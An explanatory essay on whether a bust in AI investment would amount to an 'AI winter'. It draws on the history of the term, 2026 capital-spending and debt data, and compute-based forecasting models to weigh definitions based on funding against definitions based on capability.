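# Would an AI investment bust be an AI winter?

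## What an AI winter is and how AI development is paid for

An AI winter is a period in which confidence in artificial intelligence (AI) collapses and funders withdraw their money. Most histories list two, one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s. Governments paid for much of the AI research in those decades, but private companies now pay for most AI research. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and by late 2026 many investors had begun to doubt that this spending could keep growing.

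Suppose spending on AI halves within a year, and some well-known companies close, losing their investors a great deal of money. The next year's AI systems still improve, finishing longer pieces of work with fewer mistakes. People who define an AI winter as lost money and lost confidence will say one has begun, while people who define it as research coming to a halt will say it hasn't, even if they agree on every fact in the case. There is also a factual disagreement about whether AI systems would keep improving once the money had gone, which is far from obvious.

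### The origin of the term

In 1984 the AI business was booming. Start-ups sold expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had recently launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, with self-driving vehicles as a test case, and Japan was funding a rival effort, the Fifth Generation project. That year the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel at its annual meeting on the risk that the boom would end badly. Its magazine published the transcript in 1985 as *The Dark Ages of AI*, by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues.

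Drew McDermott, the Yale professor who opened the panel, described a worst case for the next five years. The vehicles don't drive, the Japanese government gives up, every start-up fails and the large companies lose interest. A backlash then makes it impossible to get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter". The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) that the name alluded to nuclear winter, the theory that soot from a nuclear war would cool the planet. McDermott thought the scenario unlikely, but Haigh judges that it was well under way by the end of the decade.

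The transcript gives little support to the account in the encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* (Umbrello, 2021), which credits the term to Roger Schank, also of Yale, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. The entry also repeats the researcher Daniel Crevier's description of a winter as a chain reaction in which cynicism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funding bodies, and serious research stops. Minsky was not on the panel, and his name comes up only because one panellist, the *Science* journalist Mitchell Waldrop, had met him at a seminar earlier that week. Schank was on the panel, but he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

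Schank feared the effect of large companies, which were filling new AI groups with people who had read a book or two on the subject. When those groups disappointed, he expected company presidents to complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department, who could end the funding. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University restated the worry, saying that the funding would get cut off "and we won't be able to do science."

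The 1984 discussion and the later domino story both have a funding step and a research step. The panellists had little reason to separate the two, since academic AI was funded by grants. John McDermott did doubt an earlier step. He considered four kinds of mistaken expectation that funders might hold, and thought that in each case they would end up better informed about AI rather than abandon it.

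Schank also feared that research could wither while money was plentiful. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than there were researchers to spend it on. Start-ups and corporate laboratories were drawing people out of universities, and Schank warned that if nobody stayed to do the hard science, the field would find itself in its "dark ages". His scenario is the reverse of the case in which spending halves but systems improve.

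Recent definitions of an AI winter tend to emphasize funding and sentiment. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes winters as periods in which research funding dries up, industry stops investing, companies shut down pilot projects and articles appear on why the technology failed. This description leaves open whether the technology improves during such a period. But Senator uses the word only for booms that end in disillusionment, when a technology falls short of inflated hopes. A boom can also subside slowly to a sensible level, or turn out to have been justified. If spending halved while systems kept improving steadily, the result wouldn't fit neatly into any of these three categories.

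### Who pays for AI

Customers pay AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to use their systems. The developers spend much of that income, along with a good deal of investors' money, on renting computing capacity from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent), that build their own data centres. Neoclouds are newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that usually borrow heavily to buy AI chips and then rent them out. Both pay chip makers, above all Nvidia, as well as builders and power companies. These roles overlap, since Google also develops its own AI systems and sells its own chips, and Meta builds data centres on a hyperscaler's scale largely for its own products.

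Some AI developers are far from covering their costs. In *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese news report on data-centre lending, Dong (董) puts Anthropic's net loss for 2025 at $42 billion and its commitments for computing and infrastructure at more than $500 billion. A data-centre owner that leases to such a developer relies on the developer's investors as much as on the developer's customers.

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their building out of profits, but that is changing fast. In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Charles Fitzgerald, an investor who tallies the industry's accounts, finds that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after its capital spending. Borrowing fills part of the gap. According to Dong,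 the hyperscalers had issued nearly $160 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 before the end of autumn.

Smaller builders depend on lenders from the start. CleanSpark, a bitcoin-mining company, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 7.875% interest to finance a data centre it is developing for Meta. The Information covered the deal in *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Meta's payments for the finished site should eventually repay the bondholders. Banks lend on similar terms. Société Générale led a $7.1 billion debt financing for the first site of Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI and the software company Oracle.

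Companies record most of this money as capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mostly chips, data centres and power supply. Fitzgerald collected what the four largest spenders told investors to expect for 2026.

| Company | Expected 2026 spending, as of January | Expected 2026 spending, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
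| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The technology site Tom's Hardware put the same four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion. The 2026 total is nearly three times the 2024 level, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gets a larger figure, $828 billion, by taking the top of each company's range and adding up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

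These totals overstate spending on AI somewhat, because they include everything else the companies build. About $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to its cloud division. The totals also leave out data centres that other firms finance and the large companies lease. They still give a sense of scale for the opening case. Halving the 2026 total would leave about $365 billion a year, a little less than the four companies spent in 2025. That would be a disaster for a chip maker that had expanded to meet a trillion-dollar market, but researchers would still get new equipment at roughly the same rate as in 2025, a year in which AI research advanced.

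### Four things that "bust" can mean

People use "bust" to mean a fall in AI companies' share prices, a tightening of credit, a fall in capital expenditure or the failure of AI developers. Each makes the next more likely but does not guarantee it, and the last week of October 2026 shows how much they can diverge.

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day that week, erasing about $500 billion of market value. Amazon's fell roughly 7% after it published its results. Amazon still repeated its plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, and Alphabet left its own plan unchanged. Alphabet's immediate problem was partly unrelated to AI. Growth in Google's search business had slowed, while revenue at its cloud division had more than doubled. Despite the fall in share prices, the largest technology firms could still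 borrow, and they raised tens of billions of dollars in new financing that same week, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), in *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消*.

By then, credit had been tightening for weaker borrowers for months. Global issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels in October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). The four largest spenders still put over $210 billion into capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before, and their combined forecast for 2026 barely moved between July and October. Only Microsoft cut its forecast, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

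Part of the reason is contractual. At the end of September Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had yet to begin. A company with commitments that large can't halve its spending in a quarter, even if its shareholders want it to. But construction is probably becoming more dependent on credit. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, and all three plan to spend more in 2027. The more they have to borrow for this, the more construction will depend on whether bond investors are willing to lend.

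AI developers could survive a fall in capital expenditure. That spending pays for future capacity, and the machines that developers rent today would still be running. Their owners would want to keep renting them out, perhaps at lower prices if demand had weakened. A developer that had counted on larger machines, or on investors to cover its losses, would be in much more danger.

A developer can also fail because of a weak product or too much debt while the rest of the industry does well. Even if many developers fail, their technology can survive. Senator notes that none of the best-known firms that sold expert-system tools in the 1980s exists today, but Oracle and other database makers built rule-based processing into their own products.

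For the opening case, an *investment bust* means a large and lasting fall in spending on AI, so a month of falling AI share prices doesn't count.

### Compute, algorithmic progress and time horizon

How spending turns into better AI systems comes down largely to two inputs, compute and algorithmic progress.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems, and it is usually counted in arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 100 uninterrupted days. Ten thousand such chips together perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in the same time.

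The difference between the compute added each year and the compute stock, meaning all the AI computing power in working order at a given time, matters a good deal because equipment bought in a boom outlasts the boom. About 65% of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company generally expects to last six years, and the rest went on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years.

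The four largest spenders spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025, and they forecast $730 billion for 2026, which would bring the cumulative total to $1.39 trillion. If they then halved their spending to $365 billion in 2027, that total would still grow by 26%, after more than doubling in 2026. These percentages are only rough, because they ignore older equipment, spending unrelated to AI, and the fact that a dollar usually buys more computing power each year. Even so, the stock of computing power would plausibly keep growing after such a cut, but much more slowly than before. How much that would slow AI itself is one of the main points in dispute.

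Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable system. One example is the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017 that underlies today's language models. Earlier designs for language mostly processed text one word at a time, because each step depended on the one before. A transformer in training processes all the words of a passage at once, so the same chips get through far more text. If a new method reaches a given level of ability with half the compute, the developer gains as much as it would from doubling its stock of chips. Developing such methods may cost little compared with a data centre, but it isn't free, because researchers need compute to test them.

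A common measure of whether AI systems are improving is the time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Evaluators time skilled people on a large set of tasks, say in programming, then give the same tasks to the AI system and plot how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. If it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. At a stricter success rate of 80%, the same system will have a shorter horizon, perhaps 20 or 30 minutes. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the system itself may need only a few minutes to do them.

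If the time horizon of the best systems has been doubling every six months and the next doubling takes 18 months, that is a *capability slowdown*. If the horizon hardly moves for a year or more, that is a *capability stall*. A slowdown or stall that lasts for years is a *capability winter*. The measure can be misleading once the best systems complete nearly every task in the set. Evaluators then need longer tasks, and timing skilled people on projects that take weeks is slow and expensive, so a flat line may mean only that the evaluators have run out of hard enough tasks.

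## The view that a fall in funding is a winter by itself

Spending is easier to measure than AI ability, because companies publish their capital expenditure every quarter. The figures are also far more precise than the results of any test of AI ability. In February 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, projected that the hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion.

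In *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), Erich Grunewald defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment, and gave it a 5% chance of happening by 2030. He thought a proper winter always involves less funding, not just less excitement. He was answering William Eden, who had argued on Twitter that AI looked like a classic bubble. Eden thought the systems were too unreliable, hardware limits would stop them getting much better, and the products wouldn't earn enough.

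### Why money might be enough

Ordinary use of the term mostly supports Grunewald. An article that Machine Learning Times reposted describes an AI winter as the stage of past hype cycles "when enthusiasm waned and investment dried up". In *First sign of GenAI Winter?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) pointed to a drop in seed funding, the earliest money that start-ups raise. Neither description requires research to stop.

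Investors outside AI also call a shortage of funding a winter. The dictionary of the language programme A Way with Words defines *nuclear winter* as a period when investment capital is very hard to come by. Its example quotes a Silicon Valley investor who recalled in 2008 that there had been almost no deals between 2001 and 2004 and that many people had gone back to business school. The term "AI winter" also alludes to nuclear winter.

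A funding collapse also does most of the harm that people fear from a winter. After the stock market crash of 1987, venture capital financing fell from $5.2 billion in 1988 to $2.6 billion in 1991, and the number of new companies receiving it fell by 61%, according to Dataquest's *Crunch Time for VCs*. Researchers whose laboratory closes lose their jobs even if AI systems built elsewhere keep improving. Teams that took years to assemble break up, and some of their members won't come back when funding recovers.

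Grunewald had a further reason to watch investment. He blamed the earlier winters mainly on AI's failure to produce impressive results, and thought good results would have attracted substantial investment even in an economic downturn. If he was right, a collapse in investment is strong evidence that the technology has disappointed. His 5% figure depends heavily on this link. He listed other possible causes, including regulation, accidents, war and a severe recession, but thought by far the most likely was that AI would stop becoming more useful, and therefore more profitable.

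### The "internet winter" objection

Grunewald's post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called titotal guessed that the dot-com crash would meet the 50% threshold. But titotal wouldn't call 2002 to 2010 an "internet winter", because internet use kept growing.

The guess about the threshold looks right, at least for venture capital. Investors put about $100 billion into start-ups in 2000, and a partner at one venture firm told Dataquest that he expected $30–40 billion in 2001, a fall of 60–70%. Fund-raising fell even further. In 2002 venture funds raised $6.9 billion, and other funds returned $5 billion to investors. The net $1.9 billion was the smallest inflow since 1981, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venture Fund-Raising Hits 21-Year Low*.

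The claim about the word "winter" is weaker, because the investor in the dictionary entry used it for 2001–2004 when describing the same crash. It was a winter for people who made their living funding start-ups, even though people who used the internet noticed only a few websites closing. But titotal is still right that a fall in funding is weak evidence about whether the technology is still spreading and improving.

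This also affects the forecast. The commenter titotal put the chance of the same 50% fall at over 30%. Another commenter, Nick Laing, put it much higher, arguing that investment regularly booms and busts, and that a global recession could cut AI spending while development continued at nearly the same rate. Both disagreed with Grunewald about how closely investment follows capability, not about wording.

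Grunewald conceded part of the point the next day. He had chosen a loose definition to be generous to Eden, and he agreed that investment could halve without a real winter. That generosity makes sense only if a halving is unlikely. If titotal's 30% is closer to the truth, a halving could easily make Eden look right while AI systems kept improving, which is the opposite of what Eden predicted.

An "AI autumn" seemed more likely to titotal. In this scenario, investment continues at a steady rate and many people use AI for the things it does well, but advances come much more slowly, some problems prove intractable and the hype dies down. In titotal's view, this had already happened to self-driving cars. Grunewald accepted that an autumn was possible, but noted that self-driving cars hadn't met his funding test either. Companies in that field raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above their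 average for the previous decade.

Nothing like titotal's autumn had happened to language models by late 2026. The term also has no settled meaning. The blogger Carlos Fenollosa uses "AI autumn" for the worst that could follow if the present bubble burst, whereas titotal's autumn involves no market crash.

### Three definitions

These arguments suggest three ways to define an AI winter:

- **Funding alone:** investment in AI falls a long way, whatever happens to the technology.
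- **Capability alone:** the best AI systems stop improving, or improve much more slowly, for years, whatever happens to investment.
- **Both together:** investment falls a long way and the best systems also stop improving or slow down for years.

The table shows how they classify the four possible combinations, with "stalls" also covering a long and severe slowdown.

| | Capability advances | Capability stalls |
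|---|---|---|
| Funding holds | Not a winter by any of the three | A winter by capability alone. This is roughly titotal's "AI autumn". |
| Funding falls | A winter by funding alone. This is the case in which spending halves and systems keep improving. | A winter by all three |

All three definitions give the same answer when funding and capability move together. If they did so in both earlier winters, we can't tell from the history which definition people had in mind, and anyone who learned the word from those episodes could reasonably have picked up any of the three.

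Defining a winter by capability alone gives the strangest result. If systems stopped improving, it would be a winter even while companies spent record sums and hired every researcher they could find. Few people would use the word that way. When Roger Schank worried in 1984 that research might decline while money was plentiful, he called that prospect the "dark ages".

Defining a winter as both a fall in funding and a stall in progress is closest to the account in Umbrello's encyclopedia entry, in which each event triggers the next. But this definition needs a rule for how far apart the two can be. If investment halves in 2028 and recovers by 2030, and progress stalls in 2031, it is unclear without such a rule whether that is one winter or two unrelated events.

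The words "bust", "crash" and "bubble" are ambiguous in the same way as "winter", which weakens the argument that markets don't need "winter" because they already have these words. Nerlich (2025) notes in *AI winter and AI bubble* that when people began to warn of an AI bubble, others asked whether they meant a bubble in the technology or in the markets. "Bubble" also implies that investors had paid too much, but spending could halve because of a banking crisis that had little to do with AI.

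### What a 50% threshold leaves open

Estimates of annual global AI investment depend heavily on what they count. A widely used series in the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, adds up mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public share offerings. By that count, investment fell 44%, from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that decline, and hardly anyone now remembers the period as a winter.

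The drop can even cross Grunewald's threshold. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) adjusts the Stanford figures for US consumer prices, which rose by about 12% between 2021 and 2023, and with that adjustment the fall is just over 50%. Part of the fall came before Grunewald wrote, so it wouldn't settle his forecast. Still, the definition may already count 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, as a winter, so it doesn't measure what most people want to know.

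More than half of the drop came from mergers and acquisitions, which fell from $175 billion to $82 billion. When one company buys another, the money goes to the sellers, and the researchers may get none of it. Private investment, which pays for salaries and equipment, fell by only 28%.

The series also leaves out most of the current boom. Our World in Data warns that it omits publicly traded companies, firms' internal research budgets, capital expenditure and government funding. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows an 18% increase in capital expenditure over the same two years.

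| Measure, in billions of dollars | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI deals worldwide (Stanford HAI) | 361 | 201 | 582 |
| Private investment only (Stanford HAI) | 145 | 104 | 345 |
| Hyperscaler capital expenditure (Vanguard) | 131 | 154 | 416 |

Even capital expenditure is hard to compare across companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* points out that companies define it differently and that only some of them count finance leases. Epoch AI built a consistent measure from their regulatory filings. Older figures can also change. Grunewald compared his threshold with a 49% fall in corporate AI investment between 2014 and 2015, but Stanford HAI's current figures show investment rising by a third over the same period.

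Whether a fall in funding counts as a winter can depend on whether it is measured worldwide or only in America. American companies received $286 billion of the world's $345 billion in private AI investment in 2025, about 83%. If the American figure halved and the rest of the world held steady, the global total would fall by 41%, which is not a winter by Grunewald's definition. American investment would have to fall by 60% to halve the global total by itself. These figures leave out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

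Government grants are now too small to affect global AI funding much. The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI, or less than $2 billion a year. University researchers who depend on grants could therefore go through a winter much like the one the 1984 panel feared, even during a private investment boom.

The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell by 77% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took more than 15 years to return to its peak (CFA Institute, *Venture Capital*, 2024). If a winter lasted until share prices recovered, the "internet winter" would have lasted until the middle of the 2010s.

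Markets and investment can also move in opposite directions for a time. In early November 2026, analysts expected Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, even as lenders demanded noticeably higher interest from corporate borrowers and the cost of insuring against default rose, according to a research note by the investment bank Jefferies covered in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). The Jefferies columnist Christopher Wood thought the spending race might peak in 2026 or at least pause.

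Grunewald gives the traditional dates of the earlier winters as 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, about six years each, but a single sufficiently bad year would meet his definition. A minimum length would screen out false alarms such as the 2024 drop in seed funding that worried Marcus. Total AI investment rose by 26% that year and more than doubled in 2025. Even so, Fortune's *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (October 2025) offered advice on surviving a cold snap.

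The size of a fall also depends on whether one compares each year with the year before or with the peak. The Stanford HAI total fell by 30% in 2022 and by 21% in 2023. Neither fall is close to a halving, but together they left the total about 45% below its 2021 peak.

**Depth, and the height of the peak.** A 50% fall means something quite different in a fast-growing industry than in a slow one. If spending has been multiplying by a factor *g* each year, then halving it takes spending back by

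log 2 ÷ log *g* years.

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown by about 70% a year since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a halving would return spending to its level of about 16 months earlier. In an industry growing at 10% a year, it would return spending to its level of more than seven years earlier. If the four largest spenders reach $1.04 trillion in 2027 and then halve their spending, they will still spend $520 billion a year, well above the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025.

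A halving of investment would still ruin many suppliers, but the percentage alone overstates how far it would set back AI development. One could instead count a fall as a winter only if it took annual investment below its level of, say, three years earlier. After growth of 70% a year, that would take a fall of about 80%. The net inflow to venture funds in 2002 would easily meet this test, since it was the lowest in 21 years. But 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, would narrowly meet even this test, because AI deals had fallen since 2021 to $201 billion, about 9% below the $222 billion of 2020.

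### What each definition is good for

Someone deciding whether to join an AI start-up, lend to a data-centre builder or begin a doctorate needs to know about funding. A stall in capability matters to them mainly because it might scare investors later. They can sensibly define a winter by funding alone, provided the definition specifies the kind of funding they depend on, such as grants for a doctoral student or capital expenditure for a construction worker.

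People planning for advanced AI, such as officials who write safety rules and researchers who study how to control powerful systems, need to know about capability because their deadlines depend on when such systems arrive. Grunewald, who worked on AI governance, needs this too, but he defines a winter by funding. He wrote that a winter would more or less put him out of a job because there would be little left to govern. He also said that it would come as a relief, since humanity is unprepared for AI that could transform society. Both remarks assume that AI stops advancing. If investment halved and systems kept improving, there would be just as much to govern, probably with less money to do it.

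The combined definition suits historians who want to compare a future slump with the 1970s and 1980s. It works poorly as a warning, because a slump meets it only after the money has gone and the systems have failed to improve for years.

Grunewald and titotal disagree partly about the meaning of "winter." If they talked only about investment and capability, much of their argument about the internet would disappear. They would still disagree widely about how likely investment is to halve, and therefore about whether investors would abandon a technology that was still improving. Using the word can also do harm. For example, a minister who hears that an AI winter has begun may reasonably assume that AI has stopped improving and put off a safety law for a few years, when all that has happened is that some lenders have lost money.

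## The view that a bust would slow AI because progress depends on spending

AI developers improve their systems by spending money on compute, which they use to train new models and test new methods. If a developer could no longer add compute at its usual pace, its next models would be smaller than planned, and its researchers would find fewer improvements to make up for the smaller size.

AI's recent progress came while compute was multiplying every year. If that growth caused the progress, AI would improve more slowly if developers stopped buying chips, even though they would still have more chips than in any earlier year.

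Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of AI's progress so far to growing compute. In August 2026, Epoch AI still thought finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth, using Anthropic's building programme as a test case. Lenders have since grown warier, so how closely progress follows compute now matters more.

### From compute growth to longer time horizons

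Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) turned the argument into a short mathematical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They started from two trends. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found that the 50% time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's research compute, which it uses for training and experiments but not for serving customers, also grew roughly exponentially, at almost the same rate.

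The first equation of the model is

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is a multiplier for algorithmic progress, so that doubling *A* is worth as much as doubling *C*. The function *F* turns their product, the "effective compute", into a time horizon, and the model assumes only that it is smooth.

The second equation describes how methods improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> *E*<sup>λ</sup>

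Here *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is proportional to *E*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>. More experiments raise this rate, while past success lowers it because researchers have already used the easiest ideas.

Growth rates in the model are logarithmic. Something that triples every year has a growth rate of log 3, or about 1.10, and something that grows by half every year has a rate of log 1.5, or about 0.41. Taking logarithms of the first equation and differentiating gives

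growth of *Y* = ε × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

where ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon that comes from 1% more training compute when methods stay the same.

The growth of *A* depends in turn on experiments. Suppose that compute for experiments grows steadily. If methods improve very fast, *A*<sup>β</sup> outruns *E*<sup>λ</sup> and the improvement slows down. If they improve very slowly, the opposite happens. The rate settles where the two grow in step:

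growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of this adjustment takes only months while compute grows as fast as it has done. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, so that both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting gives

growth of *Y* = ε(1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, ε must have been constant too. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

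Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.454, and in an appendix they take λ/β to be about 0.95. With those values, 1% more research compute eventually lengthens the time horizon by about 0.89%. Slightly more than half of that comes directly from larger training runs, and the rest from the better methods that extra experiments produce.

### How well the data support the model

If ε is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should show a straight line for each family of models that differ in size but were built with the same methods. The lines for different families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred time horizons for Qwen from other benchmarks.

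The analysis gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. That slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size, which affects how efficiently training uses compute, varied between models. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

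The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families and covers only the direct effect of training compute. It provides no evidence on whether more experiments lead to better methods, which accounts for nearly half of the predicted effect.

The evidence for that other half is much weaker. It rests on the two trends for OpenAI, and any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Estimating how many arithmetic operations OpenAI's spending paid for takes some guesswork about which chips it used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. Most importantly, the data contain no sharp break in compute growth, so nobody has yet seen how a leading developer progresses after one.

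A bust could also slow the growth of the industry's total compute more than it slowed the leading developers. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the top laboratories, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased theirs faster than the world as a whole. They could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the total. Once they used most of the world's AI compute, their growth would depend directly on how much new capacity the industry built.

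### What slower growth would do

Suppose that growth in a developer's research compute falls from 3× to 1.5× a year. Halving capital expenditure could plausibly cause a drop of that size, since the compute stock would keep growing but much more slowly. The continuous growth rate would fall from 1.10 to 0.41, a factor of about 2.7, and the doubling time would lengthen by the same factor, from seven months to about 19.

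If a system can handle 16-hour tasks at the start, its successor three years later would handle tasks of about 565 hours on the old trend, but only about 60 hours on the slower one. That would be a severe slowdown in capability, but people who used AI at work would still notice each new version getting better.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's plans, as The Information reported them in September 2025. In those plans, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems would complete one-month tasks half the time by 2029 if the old trend continued, but not until 2033 with the planned slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay one-month tasks by seven years.

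Harder milestones are delayed longer, because more of the progress toward them comes after growth has slowed. A milestone due in 2027 would hardly move. For the same reason, delays become much longer if ε falls as models get bigger, and the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is weak evidence that it does. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

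These delays follow from a company carrying out its plans, without any bust. The plans already assumed that compute couldn't grow at the old rate forever. A bust in 2027 would slow that growth earlier, and probably more abruptly, so even fairly modest milestones would be reached later.

### What a freeze would do

In a harsher case, a developer keeps its research compute but adds none. The steady-state formula is a poor guide here because it puts the growth of *A* at zero as soon as *E* stops growing, even though researchers would still have their machines and plenty of untested ideas.

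The second equation shows what happens in the meantime. With *E* fixed, the growth rate of *A*, or *g*, is proportional to 1/*A*<sup>β</sup>. Each 1% improvement in methods therefore lowers *g* by β%. Since methods are improving at the rate *g*, this gives d*g*/d*t* = −β*g*<sup>2</sup>, and the solution is

*g*(*t*) = *g*<sub>0</sub>/(1 + β*g*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *g*<sub>0</sub> is the growth rate at the moment of the freeze. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods have been improving by a factor of about 3.5 a year, which is a growth rate of roughly 1.25. The table takes that as the starting point and sets β to 1 for illustration. Its last column uses their ε of 0.454.

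| Years after the freeze | Growth rate of methods | Methods, relative to the start | Methods if the old trend had continued | Time horizon, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3.5 | 12 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 4.8 | 43 | 2.0 |

If developers stopped adding research compute altogether for years, progress would slow gradually without quite stopping. The time horizon would only double in three years, whereas if it kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold. A slowdown that long and deep would be a capability winter, but it would take much more than a fall in share prices to cause one.

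The *AI Futures Model*, built by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, shows how much the date of a freeze could matter. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, the model put that point in 2030.

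One of the model's developers then ran it with no growth in training and experimental compute after the start of 2027. In that run, the automated coder arrived in 2039, after twelve years instead of three. When growth stopped at the start of 2029, the automated coder arrived in March 2031, only about a year later than it would have otherwise.

By 2029, developers in the model have had two more years to add chips and improve their methods, and they have much less left to do. The formula for a freeze shows why the second point matters so much. A developer that needs another *T* years of improvement in methods at the old rate will need

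(e<sup>β*g*<sub>0</sub>*T*</sup> − 1)/(β*g*<sub>0</sub>)

years with its compute frozen. This grows exponentially with *T*. If β is 0.5, improvements that would have taken 1.2 years take 1.8, but improvements that would have taken three years take almost nine. If β is 1, the three years become 33. The AI Futures Model is far more elaborate than this formula, but its two results have a similar pattern.

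Even a late freeze greatly lengthened the gap between the automated coder and superintelligence. In the model, that gap was 1.33 years by default, four years with a freeze in 2029, and well over five with a freeze in 2027.

Within three months of publishing the model, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, so these dates are later than he now expects. If the milestone is closer, a freeze in 2027 would be more like the model's 2029 case, with a delay nearer to one year than nine. Forecasters who think powerful AI is a decade away should therefore expect a much longer delay from a bust than those who expect it very soon.

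### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as training compute grows, according to recent evidence described in Epoch AI's essay on what it calls the least understood driver of AI progress. This is evidence against the assumption, used so far, that *A* is a multiplier that helps equally at every scale.

Suppose an old method needs 10<sup>20</sup> operations to reach some level of ability and a new one needs 10<sup>18</sup>, a hundredfold saving. At a higher level of ability, the old method needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the new one 10<sup>22.5</sup>, a saving of more than 300-fold. Someone who compared models at the two levels would record another threefold gain from better methods, although nobody had discovered anything new.

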